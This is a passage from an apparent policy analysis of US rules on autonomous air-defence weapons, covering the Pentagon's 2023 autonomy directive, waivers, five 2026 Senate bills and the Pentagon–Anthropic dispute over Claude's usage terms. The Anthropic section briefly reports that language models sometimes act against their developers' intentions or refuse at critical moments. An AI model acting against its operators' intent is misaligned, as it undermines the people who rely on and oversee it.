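An excluded weapon skips only the senior review and still goes through ordinary fielding approval. The Department of Defense's purchasing rules must also require a written explanation of why the weapon falls within an exclusion. Officials should prepare this before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares it to a box on a form, meant to prevent a weapon that needs senior review from going without it. The testing rules apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, whichever purchasing route it takes. Lawyers must review each weapon's purchase and any modification, and the military service must certify that the weapon's operators have had the right training.

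Suppose engineers replace the software that assigns targets in an existing battery with a frontier model. If the battery still does only supervised base defence, it needs no senior review, however new the model is. But the change requires a new legal review and new tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. Commanders must use a weapon in a manner consistent with its testing, its operators' training and its approval, so a commander who switches on the modified battery before it has been tested violates the directive. The directive has no procedure for using a weapon first and testing it later.

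The directive leaves the services free to prepare. Horowitz stresses that nothing in it regulates research, prototyping or experiments, and its definition of fielding excludes tests and exercises. During drills, a base could record which drones a frontier model would have chosen while the existing software controlled the battery's weapons. After a year of this, testers would have some evidence about the model before anyone asked to use it in an emergency. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model within an autonomous weapon.

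The directive covers only weapon systems, so it may not apply to a model that only advises a commander. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. For air defence, this change would matter most for a model that sorts decoys from warheads, because its labels influence what a person is asked to approve.

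### The waiver for urgent military need

A weapon that fits none of the exclusions can still avoid senior review through a waiver from the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Only four officials can ask for one: the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy, for research and engineering, and for acquisition. A base commander would have to persuade one of them to request a waiver, which could work for a threat that has developed over weeks but not for one 100 seconds away. The directive does not define urgent military need or limit how long a waiver lasts.

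The waiver lifts the two rounds of senior approval and the list of points senior officials must verify. The requirement to design for human judgment, the testing rules, the rules on use and the legal review still apply.

Under a waiver, the military services must still conduct a legal review, but senior officials no longer have to confirm that it is complete. The 2012 directive explicitly said that a waiver did not cover legal review. The 2023 version dropped those words, and the requirements that a waiver suspends include the officials' confirmation. The services' duty to conduct the review appears in a different part of the directive, which the waiver does not cover. Anyone drafting a waiver should restate that duty and name the official who will confirm that the review is complete.

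Very little is known about how the Pentagon has used these powers. Human Rights Watch reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. This does not rule out waivers, because a weapon with a waiver is not required to undergo the review, but there appears to be no public record of a waiver. In January 2023 an official told advocacy groups that he could not comment on individual weapons.

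Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, now requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, though the Secretary may add a classified annex. The requirement will also apply to waivers under any directive that replaces the current one.

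The committees receive notice but have no veto, and the weapon may have been in use for weeks before the notice arrives. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon also need not report when a waiver outlasts its expected duration. They recommend a further notice when that happens, and regular updates on waivers with no end date. An earlier law requires annual reports through 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons, including those that received a waiver, but Basumallik and colleagues warn that these reports might omit waivers from previous years.

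The 30-day duty to notify Congress does not apply to exclusions. A service that put a frontier model in charge of a supervised base defence would not have to send the notice, even if no army had ever used a similar system.

### Whether the 2023 text still applies

Several events in 2026 have raised doubts about whether the directive still governs. On January 9, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo. Basumallik and colleagues quote its claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement of appropriate human judgment.

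Later evidence points against that reading. The Congressional Research Service's primer, updated in late March, still presented the 2023 text, including the judgment requirement, as current policy. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS in June also treated the directive as in force. A 2023 law requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days. The memo may well have changed how eagerly officials apply the directive, but a drafter should assume that the requirement stands.

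The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The new version must fit the memorandum's policy, which calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for rigorous testing and for reliable, controllable AI. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which describes a supervisor who can stop the system better than a person who approves each shot.

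A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the pace in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might try to cause such an accident by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon, because the United States could lose its bases in an allied country as a result. This risk applies directly to base defence, where an attacker could send decoys along a route that civilian aircraft use.

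The 90-day deadline passed on September 3, and by early December 2026 the Pentagon did not appear to have published an update. It may have finished one without releasing it, and the memorandum also provided for a classified annex. For now, the 2023 text is the one to use. A drafter would be safer writing out the conditions of an exclusion in full than citing a paragraph number, because the overdue update or the yearly reviews that follow could soon change what that paragraph says.

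The Pentagon has also revised its doctrine on choosing targets, according to a June 2026 Bloomberg report based on an internal document and cited in Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). According to *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the doctrine states that humans currently initiate actions and describes a possible future move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. The reasons given were the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that the changes came from years of study.

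These accounts are second-hand and come from outlets with an interest in making American policy look alarming, so their exact wording may be unreliable. Even if they are accurate, the doctrine does not give a base commander any new permission. It describes the direction the military expects to take, and which weapons need review still depends on the directive.

### Whether the exclusion is a loophole

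Critics have called the directive too loose since it first appeared. Human Rights Watch complained in 2023 that the text explains neither what an "appropriate level" of judgment is nor who decides. It also noted that the Pentagon had softened its language on testing, from measures that "ensure" a weapon works properly to measures that provide "sufficient confidence". On base defence, it conceded that an exception for intercepting urgent or massed attacks "may be legitimate". But it described the weapons covered by the exception as semi-autonomous. They are supervised autonomous weapons, so the exception is wider than that description suggests.

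Horowitz replies that the directive mostly restates requirements that every weapon must already meet. A weapon that nobody could use lawfully would fail its legal review with or without a special policy. He calls the senior review a simple checklist, and says that systems that defend bases and ships can skip it because the existing reviews are sufficient and such systems have existed for decades. He gives the Phalanx as an example of a weapon the exclusion covers.

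This is a good justification for excluding the Phalanx, whose behaviour crews know well, but a poor one for excluding a battery run by a frontier model. Such a battery would qualify for the same exclusion because the conditions cover the weapon's use and not its software. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that autonomy itself is not the most urgent problem, and that the new danger is modern AI working in a wider range of settings than older, more bounded systems did.

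The ordinary reviews would then have to catch any flaws in the model, and there are reasons to doubt that they would. Vincent reports that Hegseth's counter-drone memo aims to speed up the approval of this class of weapon. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

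The Pentagon could close the gap by denying a weapon the exclusion if a general-purpose model selects its targets. The overdue update to the directive is an obvious place to add this condition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* also favours an update over a complete rewrite. Even before the update, a military service can ask the directive's working group to identify problems with a particular weapon. This would take time, but it would happen before an attack, when the service has time for it.

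## Drafting the exception: who grants it, for what and for how long

Anyone drafting an emergency exception has to decide what triggers it, which systems, targets and places it covers, and how long it lasts. They also have to decide who grants it, whether that person may delegate the power, what evidence is needed, when legislators are told and what a renewal requires. Each of these terms can be strict or loose. Democratic senators introduced five bills between March and June 2026 that set them differently, and the bills are useful as worked drafts whether or not any of them becomes law.

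### The 2026 bills

The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced in March, would forbid lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", but the Secretary of Defense could waive that ban for a particular system. In June, Kirsten Gillibrand of New York proposed the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which would ban autonomous weapons, with a list of exceptions. Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which has no waiver and relies mainly on design rules and testing. Adam Schiff of California proposed the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, which would write a stricter version of the Pentagon's autonomy directive into law. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, from Chris Coons of Delaware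 and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy", subject to reviews.

| Bill | Supervised defence of a staffed base | Route for other autonomous weapons | Duration | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Follows the 2023 directive | Secretary's personal waiver if human judgment or supervision falls short | One year, renewable | Within 5 days after a waiver |
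| Gillibrand | Allowed after tests and legal review | Congress approves the named system | Three years for Congress's approval | 30 days before fielding |
| Kelly | Allowed | Test director certifies unsupervised weapons | No expiry, but retesting after major updates | Twice-yearly reports |
| Schiff | Exempt from most rules if time is too short and no death or serious injury is foreseeable | Three officials approve jointly | No expiry, but new review after material changes | Twice-yearly reports |
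| Coons–Reed | Exempt | One under secretary reviews | Three years per review | 30 days before use, for unsupervised weapons |

The Coons–Reed bill has advanced furthest. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill largely follows it and adds substantial parts of Kelly's. The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026), but a July motion to bring it to the Senate floor got 50 of the 60 votes it needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). The House version that the Arms Control Association describes was less detailed, requiring the Pentagon to update its own directive but leaving most of the content to the department.

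The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* on December 8. The 4,110-page text includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones. Marcia Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reported that the House Rules Committee planned to meet on the bill the next day, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded. Anyone relying on the Senate committee's wording should first check how much of it the negotiators kept.

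### What triggers the exception

Slotkin's waiver requires "extraordinary circumstances affecting the national security of the United States". This wording can cover an attack that nobody foresaw. But it provides no way to tell when the circumstances have ended, and a Secretary could apply it to a war, a tense month or a rival's progress in AI.

Gillibrand, Coons and Reed borrow the directive's phrase "time-critical or saturation attacks" and, like the directive, leave it undefined. Schiff's bill comes closest to a measurable trigger, exempting some defences when the time between detecting a threat and having to intercept it is "insufficient to allow for individual human authorization of each engagement".

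An official can check that condition against the decision window. The low-flying hypersonic missile meets it, but the intercontinental missile does not. The sea-skimming missile meets it only if the ship needs time for a second shot.

Schiff's condition is too loose for a swarm. The exemption would apply to the 200 drones even if they flew in eight formations and one operator had time to approve engaging each formation. The bill could close this gap by referring to "each engagement or group of targets".

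The exemption also begins "In cases where", which suggests that someone applies the test attack by attack. This makes little sense for rules about how engineers design a weapon, because a battery cannot have a stop button only during slow attacks. The military service would do better to calculate the window for a particular site before fielding the weapon, assuming poor conditions, and write the result into the exception.

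A strict time test is less risky in unexpected situations than commanders may think, because if the calculation is right, the crew has time to handle any attack that fails the test. The calculation goes wrong if the inputs change, for instance if a radar breaks down and the base detects drones at half the usual distance. The drafter can cover this by letting the exception apply whenever the sensors' range falls below a stated figure.

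### Interception, and striking the attacker

Most of the bills' special treatment for defence applies only to intercepting an attack. Destroying a launcher does not stop a missile that is already in the air. The launcher may fire again, but a commander will usually have minutes to approve a strike on it, and can use them to check who is nearby and whose territory it is on. A mistaken strike on another country's soil could start a war. An enemy with many launchers could keep up a barrage for hours, so there is a case for approving strikes on them quickly, but not for letting software choose those strikes.

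Slotkin's waiver has no such limit. It restricts who can sign, but it lets the Secretary waive the ban for any autonomous weapon, including one that hunts launchers or attacks people, if the circumstances and error rate meet its conditions. Coons and Reed also exempt "any weapon system" that nobody continuously monitors, if the Secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no defence committee objects. A drafter who copies either procedure for air defence should add that the weapon may only intercept incoming weapons.

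### Objects, and people

The directive limits automatic base defence to "materiel" targets, and Gillibrand's bill would define that term to include weapons, munitions, unmanned systems, military aircraft and other military objects, but not individuals. The definition therefore seems to allow automatic fire at a crewed bomber. Schiff's exemption for urgent defence would not allow this, because it applies only if death or serious injury to any person is not a reasonably foreseeable result. Kelly's bill protects systems that intercept "incoming threats" but does not specify whether a threat can be a person.

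The strict setting, in which a person approves each shot, has few drawbacks against crewed aircraft. A bomber detected 150 km away and flying at 250 metres per second takes ten minutes to arrive, which gives an officer time to rule out an airliner and decide. A jet flying low under the radar leaves less time, but it is also the target most easily confused with a friendly aircraft coming home, so a person should still approve the shot.

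A list of permitted targets also depends on small details of wording. Schiff's exemption covers systems used only against incoming "munitions, rockets, artillery, mortars, missiles", and it also covers "unmanned aircraft systems". Read literally, the second item exempts drones, including armed ones, but not the guns that shoot at them. Schiff probably meant defence against drones, but a court or a Pentagon lawyer could find that a gun qualifies only if the approaching drone counts as a munition. That term fits a drone that explodes on impact better than one carrying a camera.

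Gillibrand's list includes "interception of surface-to-air missiles", the missiles that ground forces fire at aircraft. As written, this item would help an aircraft defend itself. If she meant interception *by* surface-to-air missiles, it would cover most of ground-based air defence. Unlike her exception for bases, the item does not mention supervision or materiel targets.

### The place

Coons and Reed would exempt any supervised system that fires at materiel targets to intercept a time-critical or saturation attack. They drop the directive's conditions that the defence be local and protect a staffed base or a crewed platform. One advantage of the looser text is that automatic defences could protect soldiers on the march without a special review. But the text would also exempt a shield over a whole country, including orbiting interceptors, if someone could supervise them.

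Gillibrand keeps the defence local, meaning that it covers a specific area or a valuable asset for a specific period that officials have approved for the system. Schiff adds that a battery loses its usual exclusion from advance review if the area in which it may fire includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. Officials must then certify that the battery can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects.

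Schiff's condition is worth copying because a drafter can apply it by looking at a map. It would affect many US bases, which have towns and airports nearby. A base in a city may need automatic defence as much as one in a desert, but officials can review its battery before an attack. A short list of named bases is harder to justify, because an enemy who learned of it could attack somewhere else. Approving a type of battery for all bases and setting a separate firing zone for each base would avoid that problem.

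### Nuclear weapons

An exception for air defence should not extend to launching nuclear weapons, because nobody can take back a mistaken launch. The need for speed supports automatic interception, but it is a poor reason to automate retaliation. Retaliating does not stop the missiles already on their way, and a president with submarines at sea can still order it after an attack.

Slotkin's bill bans the use of AI for "launching or detonating a nuclear weapon", and the Secretary's waiver does not apply to that ban. The other bills set different limits. Coons and Reed ban AI from "the decision to initiate the launch", and the Senate committee's draft adds detonation. Gillibrand also bans it from selecting nuclear targets, which the Arms Control Association notes the committee's draft does not do. An amendment filed in the U.S. House in June would also cover AI that enables the autonomous release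 of chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

Schiff's bill covers an earlier stage. It would forbid removing a human from steps "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions, including nuclear ones. This matters for missile defence because a model that distinguishes warheads from decoys produces information a president would want before retaliating. If the model labels a decoy as a warhead, the defence wastes an interceptor, but the same error in a report to the president could contribute to a nuclear war. A drafter should require a person to check the model's output before it enters any nuclear warning system.

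Schiff's exceptions, however, apply to the whole section, including its nuclear limit. The exception for urgent defence could hardly cover a nuclear launch, since it excludes foreseeable deaths, but the one for cyber capabilities has no such condition. The ban in the Coons–Reed bill applies "except as may be provided in another statute". A drafter can avoid both weaknesses by giving the nuclear ban its own section and stating that no waiver or exception in any law affects the ban unless Congress expressly repeals it.

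### Who grants the exception, and when

Slotkin's bill gives the waiver power to the Secretary of Defense "without delegation". The Deputy Secretary holds the existing power to waive senior review, so the bill would move this kind of decision up a level. If only one person can sign, waivers are likely to be rare and Congress knows whom to question. But a Secretary knows little about any particular base, and a regional commander may learn of a new threat weeks before the Secretary does.

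The need for speed during an attack is not a good reason to delegate the power to grant the waiver. The Secretary must certify in writing to the defence committees that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver. The Secretary must also certify that the system is no more likely to act against the commander's intent than trained operators are to make an error, based on their documented error rate for the same work in the same conditions.

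In Emil Michael's scenario of a hypersonic barrage, about 33 of the 90 seconds are left for a decision. In that time, an officer would have to reach the Secretary and explain the attack, and the Secretary would have to review the test results and sign. If nobody had run the tests, neither the Secretary nor a base commander with the same power could certify anything.

The bill allows five days to send Congress the notice and the certification, so a Pentagon lawyer might argue that the Secretary could approve the system by telephone and write the certification afterwards. Even on that reading, the Secretary would be certifying the results of tests that had to happen before the attack.

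A Secretary can use this waiver only by signing it before an attack, when the extraordinary circumstance is still a threat. Slotkin's text does not specify whether a threat is enough. A drafter could settle this by allowing a waiver after a credible warning of an attack that would leave the crew less than a stated time to decide. The exception should then give the base commander a separate power to use the system when the attack comes, because the Secretary can judge the test results but the commander can see the radar picture.

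Many bases would not need Slotkin's waiver for an ordinary battery. Shooting down an uncrewed drone is arguably not "lethal force", and her bill otherwise requires only that autonomous weapons comply with the 2023 directive, which already allows supervised automatic defence.

The other sponsors rely on different officials. Kelly would have the Pentagon's director of operational testing certify any weapon able to select and engage targets without supervision. The director does not develop weapons, so has less reason to approve a weak one. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds, which could make certification slow or superficial.

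Coons and Reed give both rounds of review to Michael's post, the under secretary for research and engineering, who would consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before fielding. This means the office responsible for new technology would judge whether that technology was ready. Schiff's requirement that three officials agree is slower, but there is time to get three signatures if the waiver is signed months before an attack.

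### Evidence, duration and notice

Slotkin's comparison with human operators is a demanding standard if drafters define an error carefully. In the example of 200 drones, a lone operator has time to approve shots at only 20. If each of the other 180 counts as an error because the result goes against the commander's intent, the human error rate is 90%, and a machine could beat that rate while often shooting at friendly aircraft. The text should require separate limits for wrongful shots and missed drones.

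Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quotes a memo on the Coons–Reed bill, which would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". The bill sets no numerical threshold. Its exception for unsupervised weapons depends on the Secretary's judgment that a weapon is safer and more reliable than a supervised one. The standard can therefore rise as supervised systems improve, but Congress has little to check the judgment against.

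Coons and Reed also let the under secretary "temporarily waive" the updated legal review required before fielding when the military deploys a system in a real conflict or for "compelling national interest". This is one of the few provisions in the five bills that would let a unit use a weapon before lawyers have finished examining it. The text permits the waiver "for longer than one year", which sets no maximum, so a review could remain unfinished for a whole war. The sponsors may have meant "no longer than one year".

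A longer period saves repeated testing and lets crews train on a system that stays the same, but a shorter one makes officials reassess as threats and software change. Slotkin allows one year, while Coons and Reed treat each review as valid for three years. For a frontier model, the version matters more than the date, because a company may replace the model several times before either period ends.

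Kelly requires new tests after any significant software update, though only for unsupervised weapons. Schiff requires a new review if changes to the algorithms make the weapon materially different. Coons and Reed would let a "substantially similar variant" keep its approval, but a vendor could describe almost any new release of its model that way. An exception for a frontier model should name the version and expire when the vendor changes it.

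Gillibrand's bill requires notice 30 days before fielding, while Slotkin's requires it within five days after the waiver. Early notice gives legislators a chance to object before anyone uses the weapon, but it also delays deployment and might reveal a weakness in a base's defences. However, both bills allow the sensitive parts to stay classified, Slotkin's in an annex to the notice and Gillibrand's in an annex to any request for Congress's approval.

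Under the Coons–Reed bill, a single defence committee could block an exception for an unsupervised weapon by objecting within 30 days. The courts might strike down that veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983 that one chamber of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by itself, and a committee has a weaker claim to that power than a chamber. Gillibrand's proposal avoids the problem by requiring a joint resolution, which both chambers pass and the president signs.

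### One swarm under three bills

The 200 drones are again 100 seconds from the base, and one trained operator is awake. The commander wants to give zone approval, but part of the zone lies over a town. The battery normally runs on software the Pentagon has tested. Engineers have also connected a frontier model that might assign weapons better, but nobody has tested it for this work.

Under Gillibrand's bill, the commander may use the tested software if the Secretary certified the battery at least 30 days before fielding and the approved area and period cover the attack. The commander cannot use the frontier model, because the Secretary must certify that a system has completed realistic tests and a legal review, and this model has had neither.

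Gillibrand's emergency provision lets the Secretary, in extraordinary circumstances, notify Congress up to 48 hours after the first operational use of a high-consequence type of AI, instead of 15 days before it. The provision delays only this notice. Gillibrand still requires the tests, a senior official's written approval and the separate 30-day certification for autonomous weapons.

Under Schiff's bill, the exemption for urgent defence probably does not apply even to the tested software, because falling debris could foreseeably kill someone in the town. A zone over a densely populated area therefore needs advance review. If officials completed that review last year, the commander may switch to automatic mode. Otherwise, the operator can still approve formations one at a time, but only if the system meets the bill's other rules, because most of them also cover semi-autonomous weapons.

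In open desert, the tested battery would probably qualify for Schiff's exemption, if officials read the drone clause as he seems to have meant it. The frontier model would still fail the bill's testing section, which stays in force when the exemption lifts the rules on design and review.

The Coons–Reed bill is the most permissive of the three. It exempts a supervised battery that intercepts a saturation attack, whether or not there is a town below. The exemption removes the battery from the bill's general policy, and the testing section applies only to systems covered by that policy. The bill would therefore not require anyone to test the frontier model before the officer switched it on.

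The Pentagon's directive would still require tests while it remained in force, and the bill would still ban lethal force without appropriate human judgment. But if a new directive weakened the testing rules, the bill would not replace them for exempt systems. The sponsors could fix this by applying the testing section to those systems too. The negotiators on the defence bill had the same reason to check for this gap, since the Senate committee had based its draft on the sponsors' bill.

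### Whether a temporary exception becomes permanent

An exception that an official can renew every year may last indefinitely. After the first year, crews have trained on the system and the service may have retired what it replaced, so refusing a renewal would leave a gap in the defence. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since, although each renewal is supposed to be a fresh decision.

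Slotkin's waiver has the same weakness. The Secretary must recertify the circumstances and the error rate for each renewal, but the bill does not limit the number of renewals. The provision setting a five-day deadline for a full notice covers new waivers and substantial modifications but does not mention renewals. Congress could end a waiver only by passing a law, which the president could veto.

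The alternative is a short list of permitted defences with no general waiver, but drafters cannot list attacks nobody has thought of. The Pentagon took until 2023 to extend its own exclusion to networked defences. Gillibrand's list already omits the defence of uncrewed boats, which the current directive allows, and of soldiers on foot.

For anything not on the list, Gillibrand requires the Secretary to ask Congress. A member has up to 30 days to introduce the resolution, a committee can hold it for 20 more, and the Senate may debate it for up to ten hours. An enemy could change its tactics sooner than that. Kelly's general protection for supervised interception avoids the gaps in such a list, but it is so broad that it requires little more than a supervisor.

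The case against renewals is strongest for familiar threats. Drone swarms and missile barrages are not extraordinary in 2026, and a service that expects them can test a defence and have it added to a permanent list. A waiver makes more sense for an attack that the list does not cover. The waiver could last a year and be renewed once, after which the Secretary would have to seek Congress's approval for the named system. That approval could follow Gillibrand's procedure, since its approvals expire after three years and a renewal request must certify that the system stayed within its limits.

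The drafter must specify what happens if Congress fails to act in time, which is possible even for a defence that has worked well. If the waiver continues until Congress votes, an administration can extend it by waiting. If it lapses, the base loses one system but keeps its tested weapons and can still approve fire at whole formations. Lapsing is the safer default, provided that the service has maintained those older weapons and kept its crews practised in using them.

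## When the AI company's terms forbid the use

An exception in a law or a Pentagon directive does not change an AI company's contract, so if part of a base's defence runs on a commercial model, the military may also need the company's permission. The best-documented attempt to get such permission for emergencies is the negotiation between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which began in autumn 2025 and collapsed in early March 2026. It failed even though both sides say Anthropic was willing to allow the use of its model, Claude, in at least some missile defence.

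### The terms at issue

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 they permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

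Emil Michael took charge of the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025. He thought Anthropic's terms were absurd for a military customer, and told Pirate Wires that they were 25 pages long and prohibited even planning a missile strike. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services, which made it hard for Michael to accept a list of exceptions.

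The word "lethal" might have made an exception for air defence unnecessary, since shooting down drones and missiles is arguably not lethal warfare. But Anthropic publicly described its limit as one on "fully autonomous weapons", which could include an air-defence battery. A definition in the contract could have settled whether the limit covered air defence before anyone discussed exceptions.

### Three scenarios and a telephone call

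Michael described attacks to try to show that the terms were unworkable. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base while the people there are asleep, and only an AI-controlled laser can stop them. He says Anthropic granted an exception for that scenario.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer has given different accounts of Anthropic's response to the hypersonic barrage case, which leaves 90 seconds to act. On a podcast covered in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said the company had granted an exception for this case too. He told Pirate Wires that the answer was only "maybe", and that Anthropic wanted him to call every time he needed an exception.

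The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* includes a defence official's account of a similar exchange about an intercontinental missile. Michael reportedly asked at a January meeting whether the military could use Claude to help shoot the missile down. According to the official, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in effect that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "patently false" and said the company had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm his version.

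He gave another version in a court declaration in March. He dated the remark to a meeting on December 4, 2025, and said Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call "in real time" for an exception to one of their red lines. Anthropic may have said something similar at two meetings, or somebody may have confused the dates. The district court did not decide who was right about the call, but it found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

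The two sides agree that Anthropic would have allowed some use of Claude in missile defence, but disagree about whether officers would have had to call first. "Missile defence" could mean that Claude sorts decoys from warheads for a crew, or that it chooses targets and fires. Michael says Anthropic was open to the first use, but neither side has said clearly whether Anthropic accepted the second.

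Michael and Anthropic also dispute what followed the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, in which the military used Claude through the software company Palantir. Michael says an Anthropic executive asked Palantir how Claude had been used and implied that Anthropic might withdraw it or block an operation. Anthropic says that account is false. The district court treated it as undisputed that Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use.

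### Whether anyone can list the exceptions

Michael mainly argues that nobody can list every exception in advance. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he told Pirate Wires, and on the podcast he spoke of having to predict the next 20 years. He added that the Pentagon and other agencies already have their own restrictions and safety tests, so a company's rules are an extra layer. He also wanted a supplier he could rely on not to back out partway through.

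Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a company may refuse the military's business but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can punish a president, but not a software company, for a badly fought war.

If Anthropic did ask for a call during an attack, Michael is right to object. The hypersonic case leaves 33 seconds for a decision, which is too little time to reach someone at Anthropic with the authority to decide, then describe a classified attack to them over a secure line. There might be time against an intercontinental missile, but the person answering would still have little to contribute. The district court found that Anthropic cannot see the prompts and has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model. The company's useful knowledge is about how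 Claude tends to behave, which it can share months before an attack.

Michael's argument about unpredictability is less persuasive for missile defence than for most military work, because armed forces have planned for missile attacks for decades. A contract can list permitted functions rather than scenarios like his. One clause permitting Claude to help intercept uncrewed weapons approaching a defended place would cover all three attacks he described, as well as missiles not yet built.

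Some cases would still fall outside the contract's exception, such as a crewed aircraft on a suicide attack or a hostile satellite closing in on an American one. Officers would have to use other software in those cases until the two sides amended the contract. This drawback is a stronger reason for a broad defence clause than for permitting every lawful use, which could include hunting people.

The Pentagon's autonomy directive also weakens the example because it requires tests before anyone uses a new model in a weapon. Even with Anthropic's permission, an officer would not have been allowed to connect an untested Claude to a laser during an attack.

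### Whether Claude was reliable enough

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet ready for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei told Michael by email that, based on Claude's training and testing, the company did not believe the model was safe for that use. Large language models sometimes act against their developers' intentions or make skewed judgments, which is more dangerous when they have little supervision. In a January 15 email, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not meant to second-guess how the Pentagon ran its operations. He said publicly that lethal autonomous weapons would put troops and civilians at risk.

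The company also made a moral argument that giving up the limits would contradict its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

The need for reliability depends on where the battery fires. According to SecurityWeek, Michael argued on the podcast that an autonomous response in space would carry little risk because its only target would be the incoming weapon. If Claude mistook a decoy for a warhead there, the defence would waste an interceptor, but a similar mistake over a base could bring down a friendly helicopter.

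Suppose Claude wrongly marks one friendly aircraft in a hundred as hostile, and five are in the air during the swarm attack. The chance of firing on at least one is about 5%. A commander might accept that risk if the alternative was letting 180 drones through. But the base also has tested fire-control software, and its operator can approve fire at whole formations. Claude would have to do better than those options, and neither Michael nor Anthropic has published an error rate for it in this role. On that evidence, Anthropic had the better argument in early 2026 against letting Claude fire over a base.

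An argument about what Amodei called "today's technology" does not justify a permanent ban. AI companies have released much stronger models since he wrote that. A contract that forbids a use because the model is unreliable should therefore specify what test a model must pass for the ban to end, and who runs that test.

Anthropic's position on missile defence also needs an explanation. If Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, the company could consistently allow it to advise a crew, or to act alone where mistakes would do little harm. But Michael says he obtained an exception for automatic fire at the swarm above a crowded base, which would be harder to defend.

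Some critics think the company's limits were too narrow. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, by Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, calls them "quite minimal" and points out that they may permit targeting systems that are not fully autonomous but still weaken human judgment. In the swarm case, a ban on full autonomy would still allow Claude to label all 200 drones and an officer to approve the whole list in seconds.

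### Four ways to write the permission

A contract can deal with emergencies in at least four ways, and under any of them the commander can stop using the model during an attack.

| Design | Who else can stop the use | How fast | If the model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to the vendor during the attack | The vendor, by withholding permission | As long as the call takes | The vendor can consent, but cannot retrain the model in time |
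| Written list of exceptions | Nobody for listed uses; the vendor for all others | At once for listed uses; months to add one | The military has a claim if the vendor promised that the listed functions would work |
| General defensive clause with notice afterwards | The vendor, but only for later uses | Days or weeks after the attack | The notice tells the vendor what to fix in the next version |
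| All lawful uses | Only the military's own superiors, Congress or a court | Minutes for a superior; months for a court | The military has no remedy unless the contract also promises performance |

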